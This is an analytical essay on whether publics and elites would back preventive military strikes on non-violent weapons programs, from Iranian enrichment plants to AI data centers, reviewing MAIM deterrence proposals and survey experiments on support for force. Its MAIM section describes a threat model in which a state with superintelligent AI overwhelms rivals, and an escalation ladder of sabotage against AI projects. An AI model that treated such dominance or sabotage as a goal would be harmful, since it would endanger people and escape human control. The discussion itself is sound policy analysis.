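# Public and Elite Support for Military Force Against Non-Violent Weapons Programs

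## What it means to threaten force against a program that has harmed no one

Governments that want to keep a rival from acquiring a dangerous weapon mostly rely on treaties, inspections, export controls and sanctions, but occasionally they threaten to bomb. Typically, a president announces that the country's aircraft will destroy a foreign facility if work there continues. The facility may be a uranium enrichment plant in Iran, a missile factory in North Korea or, in proposals made since 2023, a data center that trains advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Nobody has yet died from the work there. The threat raises the questions of whether the president's own country would support an attack and whether the other government would believe one is coming.

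The two answers depend on each other. A president never has to carry out a threat that persuades the other side, but if the threat fails, he or she must either start bombing or back down in front of the voters.

### The terms

A *non-violent weapons program* is work that could yield a weapon or a decisive military advantage but has not itself injured anyone or violated a border. Uranium enrichment is the standard example. Centrifuges raise the share of the isotope uranium-235 in the uranium. Uranium enriched to a few percent fuels power stations, and uranium enriched to about 90 percent can go into a bomb, but the plant doesn't hurt anyone by enriching it to either level.

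A *preventive strike* is an attack meant to stop a danger that may arise later, when no enemy attack is imminent. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor still under construction, because Iraq might one day have used it to make a weapon. A *preemptive strike* hits an enemy who seems about to attack, as when an air force bombs enemy planes while crews are loading them for a raid that night. Unlike a preemptive attacker, who can say that war was coming anyway, a preventive attacker chooses a war that might never have happened, based on a forecast that nobody can check afterwards.

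*Credibility* is the target's estimate of the chance that the other side will carry out its threat. If leaders in Tehran put the chance of an American bombing at one in ten, the threat has little credibility, whatever Washington intends. How much credibility a threat needs depends on the stakes. Suppose a government values its finished program at V and expects a strike to destroy the program and do further damage worth C. If it stops, it gains and loses nothing. If it continues and puts the chance of a strike at p, it can expect (1 − p)V − pC. Stopping is therefore better only when p is greater than V / (V + C). If the further damage equals the value of the program, the target must think a strike more likely than not before it will stop. If the further damage is three times as great, any chance above one in four is enough. If the strike would destroy only the program, C is zero and no threat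 works, because even a certain strike would leave the target no worse off than stopping.

An *audience cost* is the approval a leader loses at home by making a threat and then not acting on it. Suppose a president threatens force unless enrichment stops by June, but enrichment continues and the president does not act. If approval is then 41 percent and would have been 47 percent without the threat, the audience cost is six points.

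Public opinion can make a threat of force more or less credible. Voters may punish a leader for striking, which gives the target a reason to doubt the threat, or for backing down, which gives the target a reason to believe it, and the same voter may do both.

### Enrichment plants and data centers

A data center is a building full of computers, and the largest ones train the most capable AI systems. Like an enrichment plant, it has both peaceful and military uses. Connor Martin points out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* (2026) that some sites both host everyday cloud services and train AI. Neither kind of facility has harmed anyone, and outsiders have to guess at the purpose of both. A cascade of centrifuges may stop at reactor fuel or carry on to bomb material, and a training run may produce an office assistant, a military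 planner or a system that can do both jobs. A mistaken guess can start a war. Karl Mueller, a contributor to the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, stresses that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI matter more for stability than what the AI can do, because the fear that a rival is close to a disarming first strike could prompt preventive action even if such a strike is technically impossible.

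The differences between nuclear technology and AI are at least as important. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, observe that nuclear technology has visible infrastructure in a narrow niche, while civilian and military AI are often functionally identical. So a strike on a data center would disrupt daily life for many bystanders in a way that the loss of an enrichment plant would not. When Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centers of Yandex, a Russian internet company, in October 2026, people across Russia had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating the streets.

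Inspectors can measure how close a sample of uranium is to weapons grade, so a country can threaten to attack if a rival's enrichment passes a set level. AI development has no comparable measure. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that a country pursuing artificial superintelligence (ASI) could expand its computing capacity and training runs in small steps, none of which would stand out enough to provoke an attack.

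Data centers are physically the easier target. They are large and fixed, and Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) add in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the heat they give off makes them hard to put underground. It is less clear what a strike would achieve. After Iranian drones hit three Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, Amazon could not recover customer data stored only at two of those sites, but most customers resumed work elsewhere from backups. A developer can also back up a trained AI model, though it cannot replace the chips as quickly.

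Those drone attacks show that data centers are already targets in war. Iranian state media justified the one in Bahrain on the grounds that the site supported American military and intelligence operations, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. But Iran was already fighting the United States, and Ukraine was responding to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers. Iran has since threatened further attacks. In November 2026 its security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said that Iran would hit American-owned AI data centers in the Middle East if President Trump resumed military action, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran's Security Chief Threatens to Strike US Data Centres* (2026). Rezaei said the aim was to wreck the American economy. None of these cases involves bombing a data center in peacetime to stop the AI it might produce.

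### Who has proposed it

The best-known early call to threaten force against AI development came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who holds that if anyone builds a sufficiently powerful system with present methods, everyone on Earth will die. In March 2023 he urged a worldwide halt to large training runs in a TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*. If a country outside the agreement assembled a large cluster of AI chips, he wrote, governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and should fear a shooting conflict less than a breach of the moratorium. Critics accused him of calling for violence, and some took him to mean nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky denied that he meant nuclear strikes, but confirmed that he would want the data center destroyed even if its owner had nuclear weapons, and cited Osirak as a precedent. He did not expect any government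 to adopt the idea. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the companion website to his later book with Nate Soares, says more mildly that signatories may need to use military force against a state that presses ahead despite international pressure.

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang made a proposal closer to ordinary strategic thinking in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They argued that a state with sole control of AI far beyond human ability could overwhelm its rivals and perhaps even neutralize their nuclear weapons. They expected rivals to sabotage such a project first, and the threat of sabotage to discourage anyone from trying. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. They presented it partly as a description of where the great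 powers already stand and partly as a policy that could be made safer through inspections and agreed steps of escalation.

The steps run from covert sabotage through cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. Delaney, drawing on the paper and his own thinking, described a longer sequence: cyberattacks on training runs, unattributed sabotage such as hiring criminals to cut cables, assassination of researchers, conventional missiles, and finally nuclear weapons. He thinks each step is much less likely than the one before. He guessed that if China expected American superintelligence to leave it powerless, there would be a 60 percent chance of attacks that delayed American AI by six months or more.

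Public opinion starts to matter near the top of this escalation ladder, because a government can order a cyberattack in secret but cannot hide the bombing of a building in another country. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI companies learned to withstand hacking and sabotage, the whole scheme would depend on threats of ballistic attack, which would be dangerously unstable.

Iskander Rehman of RAND and his colleagues raised a further difficulty, the case above where C is zero. They argued that a state that halts its AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so even a threat it fully believes may not stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that threats could still steer a determined state away from the riskiest methods and make it spend heavily on protection. They added that the state could face worse if it persisted, which means that C is not zero. That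 is a reasonable answer, but it makes the scheme depend more on the threat of open force, and so on whether anyone would believe that threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as "preemption" and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. By the usual distinction, both are preventive rather than preemptive, since a state that trains a powerful AI is not about to launch an attack. They would reply that a rival's sole possession of superintelligence is itself an imminent threat to everyone else's existence. The disagreement is over whether the attack itself must be imminent, or only the point after which no defense is possible. Citizens may not care about the legal category, but they may well care whether a president tells them that an attack is imminent or that defense will soon be impossible.

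Hendrycks and Khoja are confident that once security experts understand the danger and norms shift, "it will not be difficult for states to diplomatically and domestically justify" disrupting a rival's project, but they cite no polls or experiments. Delaney thinks missile strikes on civilian AI projects are far outside current norms, though he acknowledges that strategic ideas can change quickly.

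The idea has nonetheless reached Washington's think tanks. In 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a former White House official, considered what the United States might do if China were about to reach human-level AI first. In the passages quoted in TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, Stokes puts infiltration and cyberattack first and calls missiles and bombs the final and most dangerous option, though the headline makes him sound eager to use them. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times responded in *Military strikes on China's data centers?* that such talk was "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons.

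### How to read a poll and a survey experiment

Evidence on public opinion comes mainly from polls and survey experiments. In a poll, researchers ask a sample of people a question to measure the level of support, such as the percentage who would favor bombing a plant. In a *survey experiment*, researchers randomly assign respondents to read different versions of a short fictional scenario, called a *vignette*. Because the assignment is random, a difference in the answers that is too large to be due to chance must come from the wording.

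Suppose 1,000 people read that a hostile country is building a facility and that the president wants to bomb it. Half are told that the weapon is one year away, and the other half that it is ten years away. In the first group 54 percent support the strike, and in the second 46 percent do. With support near 50 percent, the standard error of the difference, which measures how much it typically varies by chance, is √(0.25/500 + 0.25/500), or about 3.2 points. By convention, researchers look for a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, which here is 6.2 points. The eight-point gap meets that threshold. A gap of four points would not, so the experiment would be inconclusive, but it would not show that timing makes no difference.

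In studies on this subject, a true effect of exactly six points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. An effect has to be nearly nine points to have an 80 percent chance of being detected. Differences between subgroups are even harder to detect. If each group is half Republicans and half Democrats, the measured effects of the timing on the two parties must differ by about 12 points for the difference to be statistically significant.

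The experiment's 54 percent is not a reliable estimate of the share of the country that would support a real strike. The scenario is invented and leaves out most of what a real crisis would contain, and the sample may not resemble the nation. The effect of changing a detail in the scenario may still carry over to a real crisis. A good national poll gives a better estimate of overall support, but one question rarely shows why people answered as they did.

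Poll results also depend on whether people are asked before or after an attack. Suppose that before an attack, a poll offers a choice of negotiation, sanctions, sabotage and bombing, and 20 percent choose bombing. Afterward, 45 percent say they approve of what the president did. These invented figures need not conflict. Someone who preferred sanctions may still find a completed strike acceptable, and others will have changed their minds because their party defended the attack or because they now know that no pilot died. Polls on the American strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 make sense only if one separates preference beforehand from approval afterward. A president weighing an attack cares mostly about later approval, but the threatened government can see only current preferences and has to guess how opinion will change.

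There are three main views of how the public responds to the prospect of force against a weapons program that has harmed no one. The first is that people will support force if the program frightens them enough. The second is that they are reluctant to strike a country that has not attacked, and want diplomacy tried first. The third is that most people have no settled opinion about a distant weapons plant until their leaders give them one, so a poll taken before a strike is a poor guide to support afterward.

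## The view that publics will back force against a program they fear

People who expect the public to support a strike on a weapons plant assume that citizens weigh how serious the danger is, whether an attack would remove it, and what losses it would bring. On this view, the fact that the other country has hurt no one so far matters to citizens only as a clue to what it will do later.

On this view, a citizen supports a strike if q × s × L is greater than c, where q is the chance, in the citizen's mind, that the program will end in disaster, s is the chance that a strike would prevent the disaster, L is the loss the disaster would bring, and c is the harm from the strike itself, in deaths, expense and retaliation. Suppose that L is 100 and c is 5. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of disaster and thinks a strike is 90 percent likely to work expects a benefit of 9 and supports it. Someone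 who sees the same chance of disaster but thinks a strike is only 45 percent likely to work expects a benefit of 4.5 and opposes it. People answer pollsters roughly as if they had done this calculation, though they haven't.

On this view, support should rise as the danger seems greater and success seems more likely. If both are high enough, a majority should back an attack on a country that has attacked nobody. The view doesn't consider who started the fight, so it leaves out the objection that striking first is wrong. The dispute with those who expect the public to be reluctant is largely about how much that objection reduces support.

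### A goal that nearly everyone shares

The polling firm Gallup regularly reads Americans a list of possible foreign policy goals and asks how important each should be. In February 2026, 80 percent said that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction was very important, according to Gallup's *Top U.S. Foreign Policy Priority* (2026). Gallup (2025) put the figure at 83 percent a year earlier, and Gallup (2017) put it at 84 percent. Of the 11 goals on the 2026 list, only preventing international terrorism scored higher. This goal of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has been near the top in all eight polls since 2001 that included it.

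Republicans and Democrats agree on this goal but not on much of the rest of the list. In the same poll, fewer than half of Republicans thought it very important to work with NATO or to defend the security of allies. Support for the goal has stayed steady under four presidents from two parties since 2001, which is good evidence that people hold this opinion themselves rather than taking it from whoever is in office.

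But rating a goal as very important doesn't imply support for using force to achieve it. Gallup's question doesn't mention bombing, sanctions or inspections, and respondents can call every goal very important without giving anything up. In 2026, 76 percent gave that answer about securing adequate energy supplies for the United States, but that doesn't mean they would send troops to seize an oil field.

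Polls about a particular program bear a little more directly on this view. Two days before American and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February 2026, AP-NORC's *Trust in Trump's decision making on the use of military force overseas* (2026) reported that 80 percent of American adults were at least moderately concerned that Iran's nuclear program posed a direct threat to the United States, including 48 percent who were very or extremely concerned. But 56 percent had little or no trust in President Trump's judgment about using force abroad. Because the 80 and 56 percent total 136, at least 36 percent of adults must have both worried about the program and had little or no trust in his judgment. Semafor's *Americans see thwarting nuclear weapons as top US priority* (2026) noted, when Gallup released its figures, that most Americans disapproved of the bombing once it had begun.

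A defender of the view can explain this by arguing that people who distrust a president expect him to bungle the strike or stumble into a longer war, which lowers s and raises c without reducing their fear. That may well be true, but the same reasoning can explain any poll result, because high support can be attributed to fear and low support to doubts that the strike would work. Finding out whether fear affects support requires a survey experiment that varies how frightening the program looks.

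### A country six months from a bomb

The experiment that most later researchers have copied was designed to study why democracies almost never go to war with one another. In *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013), Michael Tomz of Stanford University and Jessica Weeks of the University of Wisconsin–Madison tested their suspicion that part of the reason is voters' reluctance to attack other democracies in particular. They needed a dispute in which a democracy might consider attacking first, so they chose one over a weapons program.

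Tomz and Weeks had American and British respondents read about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons and would have its first bomb within six months. The country had refused all requests to stop. Its motives were unclear, but a bomb would let it blackmail or destroy other countries. The respondent's own country could prevent it from making any bombs by attacking its nuclear sites now. Tomz and Weeks randomly varied whether the country was a democracy, whether it was an ally, how much it traded with the respondent's country and how strong its conventional forces were. Respondents said whether they would favor an attack on the nuclear sites.

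The text specified the alliance, the trade and the military strength because someone who reads only that a country is a democracy may picture a friendly trading partner and react to the friendship. With those facts fixed, any remaining gap between democracies and other countries is harder to attribute to them.

About 53 percent of Americans favored the attack when the target was not a democracy, and about 42 percent when it was. In Britain the figures were about 34 and 21 percent. The target's regime made a difference of 11 points in the United States and 13 in Britain, well beyond what chance would produce in samples of that size.

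Roughly half of Americans were willing to carry out a preventive strike against a nondemocracy over a weapons program that had harmed no one, and four in ten were willing to strike a democracy. That is a lot of support for a war of choice, and it is the strongest single result in favor of this view.

The scenario also favored the strike. Diplomacy had failed, the deadline was near and known, and the text made success seem almost certain. In a real crisis, intelligence agencies disagree about the deadline, more talks are usually proposed, and engineers can rebuild what bombs destroy. In terms of the formula, Tomz and Weeks set s close to one and q fairly high. Only a slim majority of Americans and a third of Britons favored a strike under those conditions, so the public seems unlikely to demand one under worse conditions unless something the vignette left out, such as a president's appeal,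 raises support.

Tomz and Weeks also asked follow-up questions to learn why regime type mattered. Respondents saw a democracy with a bomb as less of a threat than an autocracy with one, and they thought it more immoral to attack a democracy. These two perceptions accounted for most of the effect. Expectations about the strike's cost or chance of failure accounted for little, which is not surprising because respondents had already read whether the strike would work.

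The finding about threat supports this view, because support for force fell when the same bomb looked less dangerous. The finding about morality fits less well. If people weighed only dangers and burdens, it would not matter to them that attacking one country felt more wrong than attacking another. Tomz and Weeks also randomized the regime, not the fear. Someone who has just refused to bomb a country may justify the refusal afterward by saying the country wasn't much of a threat. The experiment therefore gives much stronger evidence that regime type changes support than it gives about the reasons.

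Other researchers have since repeated the design in many places. Robert Johns and Graeme Davies had already found in 2012, using a similar scenario in the United States and Britain, that people were less willing to attack a democracy. The broadest test is *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States* (*American Political Science Review*, 2024), in which Bassan-Nygate, Renshon, Weeks and colleagues ran four well-known experiments in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States. They found that the reluctance to strike democracies was not unique to Americans.

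Bell and Quek (2018), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, gave a version of the scenario to a large sample in China and found the same reluctance to attack democracies. This is a problem for the theory that citizens of democracies spare each other out of fellow feeling, since the Chinese respondents do not live in a democracy. It fits better with the idea that democracies look less dangerous, to outsiders as well as to one another. It also means the result is evidence about publics in general, not only about voters who can remove their government.

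### Whether the word "democracy" stands in for race

A respondent who reads that a country is a democracy may fill in details that the text leaves out. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, reran the nuclear scenario and then asked people to guess what the country had been like ten years earlier, on nine points that the text had not mentioned. People who had read about a democracy were more likely to guess that most of the population had been white than people who had read about a nondemocracy.

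Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025), in *Separate but Unequal*, argued that this result undermines the whole line of research. They claimed that when Americans read that a country is a democracy, they assume it is white and hesitate to bomb it for that reason. They concluded that "the democratic peace in public opinion is, largely, an ethnocentric and racialized peace". If so, the 11-point gap in the American experiment would have more to do with the assumed race of a country's people than with what its government might do with a bomb.

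Tomz and Weeks (2025), in *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, defended their finding by reanalyzing data from Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy and from Dafoe's team. They first expressed the racial argument as a chain, in which α is the amount by which the word "democracy" raises the belief that a country is mostly white, and β is the change in support for a strike that this belief produces. The total effect of democracy on support is α × β + γ, where γ is its effect through all other routes. If either α or β is zero, race explains none of that effect.

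The evidence on α is thin. In the survey by Dafoe and colleagues, about 16 percent of people who had read about a democracy thought it likely that the country had a white majority, compared with 6 percent of people who had read about a nondemocracy. That is a real difference, but most people in both groups did not picture a white country. The survey also asked people to describe the country in their own words. Two coders who did not know which version each person had read found no mention of skin color in hundreds of answers, and fewer than one respondent in twenty used a loosely ethnic word such as "Western" or "Middle Eastern".

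Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy offered a second kind of evidence for α, taken from a statistical map of English that places words close together when writers use them in similar contexts. Words about democracy lay nearer to "white" and "European" than to "non-white" and "non-European". When Tomz and Weeks repeated the analysis with the US government's racial categories, words about democracy lay nearer to words for Black and Hispanic people than to words for white people. Tomz and Weeks concede that people may make assumptions about race without writing them down or noticing them, and suggest that psychologists' tests of unconscious association might detect such assumptions.

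Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy ran an experiment in which some respondents learned only whether the target country was a democracy, while others also learned whether its people were mostly white or mostly nonwhite. Respondents who were told the race were still less willing to strike a democracy than a non-democracy, by 0.25 points on the survey's scale of support. That estimate was statistically significant, at 2.41 times its standard error. The difference between white and nonwhite targets was only 1.43 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

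There may still be a real race gap. The two comparisons used the same people, divided evenly each time, so their standard errors should be nearly equal. That would make the estimated race gap about three fifths as large as the democracy gap, or roughly 0.15 points. Race can explain the effect of democracy only to the extent that the word "democracy" makes people think of a white country, and that belief rose by 10 percentage points. If the 0.15-point estimate is correct and runs in the direction the racial theory predicts, race would contribute 0.10 × 0.15, or 0.015 points. That is about 5 percent of the 0.31-point gap between democracies and nondemocracies when the text said nothing about race. This rough estimate combines two different samples, and the share would be higher if many people picture a white country without admitting it, but it would have to be far higher to support the word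 "largely".

Another test in the same experiment was inconclusive. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy had preregistered a test of whether democracy mattered less once respondents knew the country's race. The effect of democracy fell from 0.31 points to 0.25, a 19 percent drop that Tomz and Weeks report is not statistically significant. But the margin of error is wide enough to include both no drop and a drop of the full 0.31, so an experiment of that size could not have told the two theories apart this way. The evidence that democracy matters in its own right is the 0.25-point effect that remained when all respondents knew the race.

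In the published article, Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy also argued that telling people a country is white should change nothing, because people who read "democracy" already assume it is. Tomz and Weeks point out that, on the same theory, people who read about a nondemocracy assume it is nonwhite. Telling them it is white should therefore make them more reluctant to strike and close the gap in support for striking the two kinds of country, but the gap did not change in the data.

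The remaining evidence on race comes from a second, larger survey, in which democracy appeared to have a smaller effect when the text called the country nonwhite, though the result fell just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07). Even if the pattern is real, it could have two explanations. People may have been picturing a white democracy until the text corrected them, as the theory holds. Or they may care less about how a country is governed when its people are not white, which would be a different prejudice and would leave the original finding in place. The survey's design cannot distinguish between these explanations. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy also expected the racial pattern to be strongest among respondents who look down on other cultures, but Tomz and Weeks found a significant difference between those respondents and the rest in only one of three comparisons.

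Tomz and Weeks have an obvious interest in the outcome, since their best-known result is under attack. Their reanalysis is still the more convincing, mainly because so much of it runs tests that their opponents had promised in advance and then not reported. The dispute changes the forecast very little for the programs that governments have actually threatened. Iran, North Korea and China are not democracies, and the American government's categories do not class their main populations as white, so both accounts put them among the countries that Americans would be readiest to strike. The dispute matters more for the claim that people respond to danger, since an inspector's report will not reassure a voter who fears a country because of who lives there.

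### How far usefulness outweighs moral rules

The chance of success matters as much in the formula as the danger does, but Tomz and Weeks held it fixed. The clearest test of its effect comes from research on nuclear weapons. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) asked Americans about an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was working on a nuclear bomb. The United States could strike it with conventional or nuclear weapons, and the number of civilian deaths was the same either way. The nuclear strike always had a 90 percent chance of success, while the conventional strike had a 90, 70 or 45 percent chance, depending on the version.

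When the nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to succeed, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. That share rose to about two fifths when the conventional strike's odds of success fell to 70 percent, and to about half when they fell to 45 percent. The difference in effectiveness thus moved some 30 percent of Americans toward a weapon that no country has used in war since 1945. Those who still opposed the nuclear strike did so mainly because they feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies, which is also a concern about consequences.

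Supporters of the view can argue that if many people set aside the prohibition on nuclear weapons when a nuclear strike works better, they should more readily set aside a reluctance to strike first with ordinary bombs. The argument has some force, but the experiment differs from a strike on an enrichment plant in two ways that would raise support for attacking. Respondents were mainly comparing weapons rather than deciding whether to attack at all. The laboratory also belonged to al-Qaeda, which had already killed nearly 3,000 people in the United States, so respondents had little reason to doubt that it would use a bomb.

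If people do care this much about the odds of success, a government can make the threat of a strike less credible by building its plant under a mountain. Bombs are less likely to reach the plant, and voters in the other country are less likely to support a strike that will probably fail. A program looks most frightening when it is nearly finished, but by then the scientists have learned what they need to know and may have moved equipment elsewhere. The greater danger therefore raises support for a strike, while the lower chance of success reduces it.

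Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, tested moral rules in a much more extreme case. Respondents imagined a war in which Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier, American troops had invaded in response, and the invasion had stalled. The president could press on toward Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender by dropping a nuclear weapon on the city of Mashhad. When the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, more than half of respondents preferred it to the ground war. When it would kill two million, slightly under half preferred it, but about six in ten said they would approve if the president went ahead. Support was higher, at about two thirds, for a conventional air attack that would kill 100,000 civilians.

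Later work suggests that those startling numbers depend a good deal on how the researchers asked the question. Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, repeated the question about bombing an Iranian city with conventional weapons and added versions that raised the law and ethics of war. They found that a strong majority of Americans think it wrong to target civilians, and judged that most would probably oppose such a bombing in real life. Survey respondents choosing between two bad options may not think about the rule against targeting civilians, but someone would probably raise it in a real national debate. Koch and Wells (2021), in *Still Taboo?*, found that support for using nuclear weapons fell when respondents learned more about what the weapons do.

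Koch and Wells's reply does less damage to the view than Carpenter and Montgomery's. Koch and Wells's respondents behaved much as the formula predicts, because a fuller account of the destruction raises c, and support should fall as c rises. The result mainly suggests that a bare vignette leads people to underestimate the harm force does. Carpenter and Montgomery's finding is harder to reconcile with the view, because reminding people of a rule tells them nothing new about dangers, odds or costs. It agrees with what Tomz and Weeks found about morality, though the scenarios were very different.

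Sagan and Valentino's Iran also differs from a country that is merely enriching uranium because it attacked first, so their respondents were deciding how to win a war that the other side had started. The al-Qaeda scenario has the same feature, but the country in the experiment by Tomz and Weeks never attacks anyone in any version. None of these experiments varied whether the target had attacked first while keeping the danger equal. Comparing levels of support across the three studies cannot fill the gap, because the weapons, stakes and enemies all differ. These experiments therefore cannot measure how much support a government loses by striking first.

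## The view that publics resist striking a country that has not attacked

Citizens who accept that a foreign program is dangerous may still think their country has no right to bomb it. In everyday morality, the person who hits first is to blame, and fear of what the other person might do next year is a poor excuse. International law has a similar rule in Article 51 of the United Nations (UN) Charter, which recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether that covers an imminent attack, but few would extend it to one that may come in five years.

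An attack also shows voters that the enemy is willing to kill them. When a country has only a weapons program, voters have to rely on their own government's account of the program's purpose. They have reason to be wary of such claims, because the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely over weapons programs that inspectors then failed to find.

People who expect the public to be reluctant would therefore add a term to the earlier formula, in which a citizen supports a strike if q × s × L is greater than c. If m is how wrong it feels to strike first, the citizen supports a strike only if q × s × L is greater than c + m. Suppose again that L is 100, c is 5, and a strike is 90 percent likely to work. Someone who sees nothing wrong with striking first will support the strike once the chance of disaster passes about 6 percent. If m is 10, that threshold rises to about 17 percent. So someone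 who objects to striking first on principle will still support a strike if the danger is great enough.

When the enemy attacks, m drops to zero, but q also jumps because a country that has just attacked looks likely to attack again. Higher support after an attack could come from either change.

### Restraining an aggressor or changing a government

In 1992 the political scientist Bruce Jentleson argued that Americans are "pretty prudent" about war. In his account, they support force more readily to restrain an adversary that is behaving aggressively abroad, as in driving Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, than to change how another country is governed, as in arming rebels against Nicaragua's government in the 1980s.

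Jentleson thought the American public drew this distinction in the years after post-Vietnam caution had faded. *Are the American People Pretty Prudent* (Oneal et al., 1996) tested the idea on all 38 major uses of force in American foreign policy crises from 1950 to 1988 and found no support for treating those later years as a separate period. *Still Pretty Prudent* (Jentleson and Britton, 1998) then extended the theory to conflicts after the Cold War and added humanitarian intervention as a third purpose. It reported that the main objective of the use of force explained changes in public support better than the alternatives it tested.

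These studies compare real crises, which differ in many ways besides their purpose. Wars to change a government tend to last longer and need ground troops, so voters who dislike them may be objecting to the length of the war or the use of ground troops rather than to its purpose. A list of uses of force also leaves out attacks that presidents considered and rejected, such as a strike on China's nuclear program in the early 1960s.

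A strike on an enrichment plant falls between Jentleson's two categories. It is closer to restraint, because it aims to limit what a country can do to others and leaves the government in place. But in the clear cases of restraint, the other country has already committed aggression abroad, as Iraq did when it invaded Kuwait. Building a plant on one's own territory is not aggression in that sense. On balance, the distinction predicts middling support, which matches the roughly even split among Americans in the experiment by Tomz and Weeks, though almost any theory could account for a middling figure.

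The president's stated aims can also change a strike's purpose from restraint to internal change. An air raid that only destroys centrifuges is close to restraint, but if the president also urges the population to overthrow its rulers, the purpose becomes internal change. The purpose may shift even without such an appeal, because engineers can rebuild a plant, and a president who has bombed it twice may conclude that only a new government will stop the work. Under Jentleson's theory, a campaign that began with decent support would lose it once its purpose became internal change.

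### Before an attack and after one

A direct test of whether people need a provocation would use three versions of a scenario, with the same enemy and the same expected deaths. In the first, the enemy has already hit a city. In the second, crews are fueling the missiles, so a strike would be preemptive. In the third, the missiles may be ready in five years, so a strike would be preventive. If citizens weigh only the danger and the likely losses, support should be about equal in the second and third versions, provided they think an attack is equally likely in both and a strike is equally likely to stop it. If they object to striking first when no attack is imminent, support should be lower in the third version than in the second.

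Tomz and Weeks gave every respondent the same deadline of six months, which is too far off for a preemptive strike but close enough to make waiting look risky. Their results can't show how much support would change if the bomb were a day or a decade away.

Public opinion after real attacks is consistent with the idea that provocation matters. Maxey (2025) describes unprecedented American support for military action and presidential authority after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But those attacks also changed what Americans believed about the danger, so m cannot be separated from q in this case.

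There is also some evidence that Americans are less reluctant to strike first when they think their own safety is at stake. According to openDemocracy's *Use of force*, survey data suggest that most Americans are heavily biased toward protecting American lives and national security when they judge the ethics of war. If so, reluctance to strike first should matter least when a program seems to threaten the United States directly, and more when it mainly threatens other countries.

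### When the United Nations approves

An attack on a country that has not attacked anyone may look less like aggression if other countries endorse it. Researchers tested this in 2013 with 4,214 people in Brazil and 5,744 in China, and in 2015 with another 2,500 in China. They adapted Tomz and Weeks's nuclear scenario but called the countries "Country A" and "Country B", partly because Chinese rules forbid direct survey questions about national security policy.

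Respondents read that Country A could attack Country B's nuclear sites and would almost certainly win a war. The researchers randomly varied whether Country B was a democracy and whether the UN had authorized the use of force. Respondents then chose whether Country A should attack. The table gives the percentage who said it should.

| Sample | Target | UN authorized force | UN did not authorize force |
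|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2013 | Nondemocracy | 47 | 31 |
| Brazil, 2013 | Democracy | 38 | 26 |
| China, 2013 | Nondemocracy | 56 | 49 |
| China, 2013 | Democracy | 54 | 45 |
| China, 2015 | Nondemocracy | 58 | 49 |
| China, 2015 | Democracy | 58 | 44 |

UN approval raised support by about 14 points in Brazil and by 8 and 12 points in the two Chinese samples, averaged over both kinds of target. The target's form of government changed support by about 8 points in Brazil and less than 3 in China, where the difference may be due to chance. The Chinese result is weaker than Bell and Quek's finding that Chinese respondents were reluctant to attack democracies.

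Country B behaved identically in every version, so UN permission was enough to win some respondents' support for an attack without any new act of aggression. But even with permission, fewer than half of the Brazilians favored attacking a nondemocracy. The experiment also can't separate the effect of UN approval from the effect of refusal, because every respondent read either that the UN had authorized force or that it had not. A government that never asks the UN might lose less support than the difference between those two groups.

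Political scientists have two main explanations for the effect. Joseph Grieco and his co-authors argued in 2011 that Americans treat an international body's approval as a second opinion that using force is good policy. On this account, approval raises q or s by persuading people that the danger is real or that force will work. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz argued that approval by the UN Security Council makes an attack legal and so gives it moral authority, which lowers m. The Brazilian and Chinese results fit both explanations. Chinese respondents may also have read UN approval as their own government's consent, since the Security Council can authorize force only if Beijing doesn't veto it.

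A government planning a preventive strike will rarely have this advantage. China and Russia can veto any resolution, so the Security Council would never authorize an attack on Chinese facilities. Support from allies is easier to get, but allies are less convincing as neutral judges.

### Damage done by computer

Cyberattacks offer another way to test whether people support military force only in response to violence. A hacker can steal billions of dollars or shut off a city's power without physical violence. Unlike a weapons program, a cyberattack is a hostile act that does immediate harm, so it should draw more support for force. If people hesitate to bomb a country over a damaging cyberattack, they have even more reason to hesitate over a weapons program that has done no damage.

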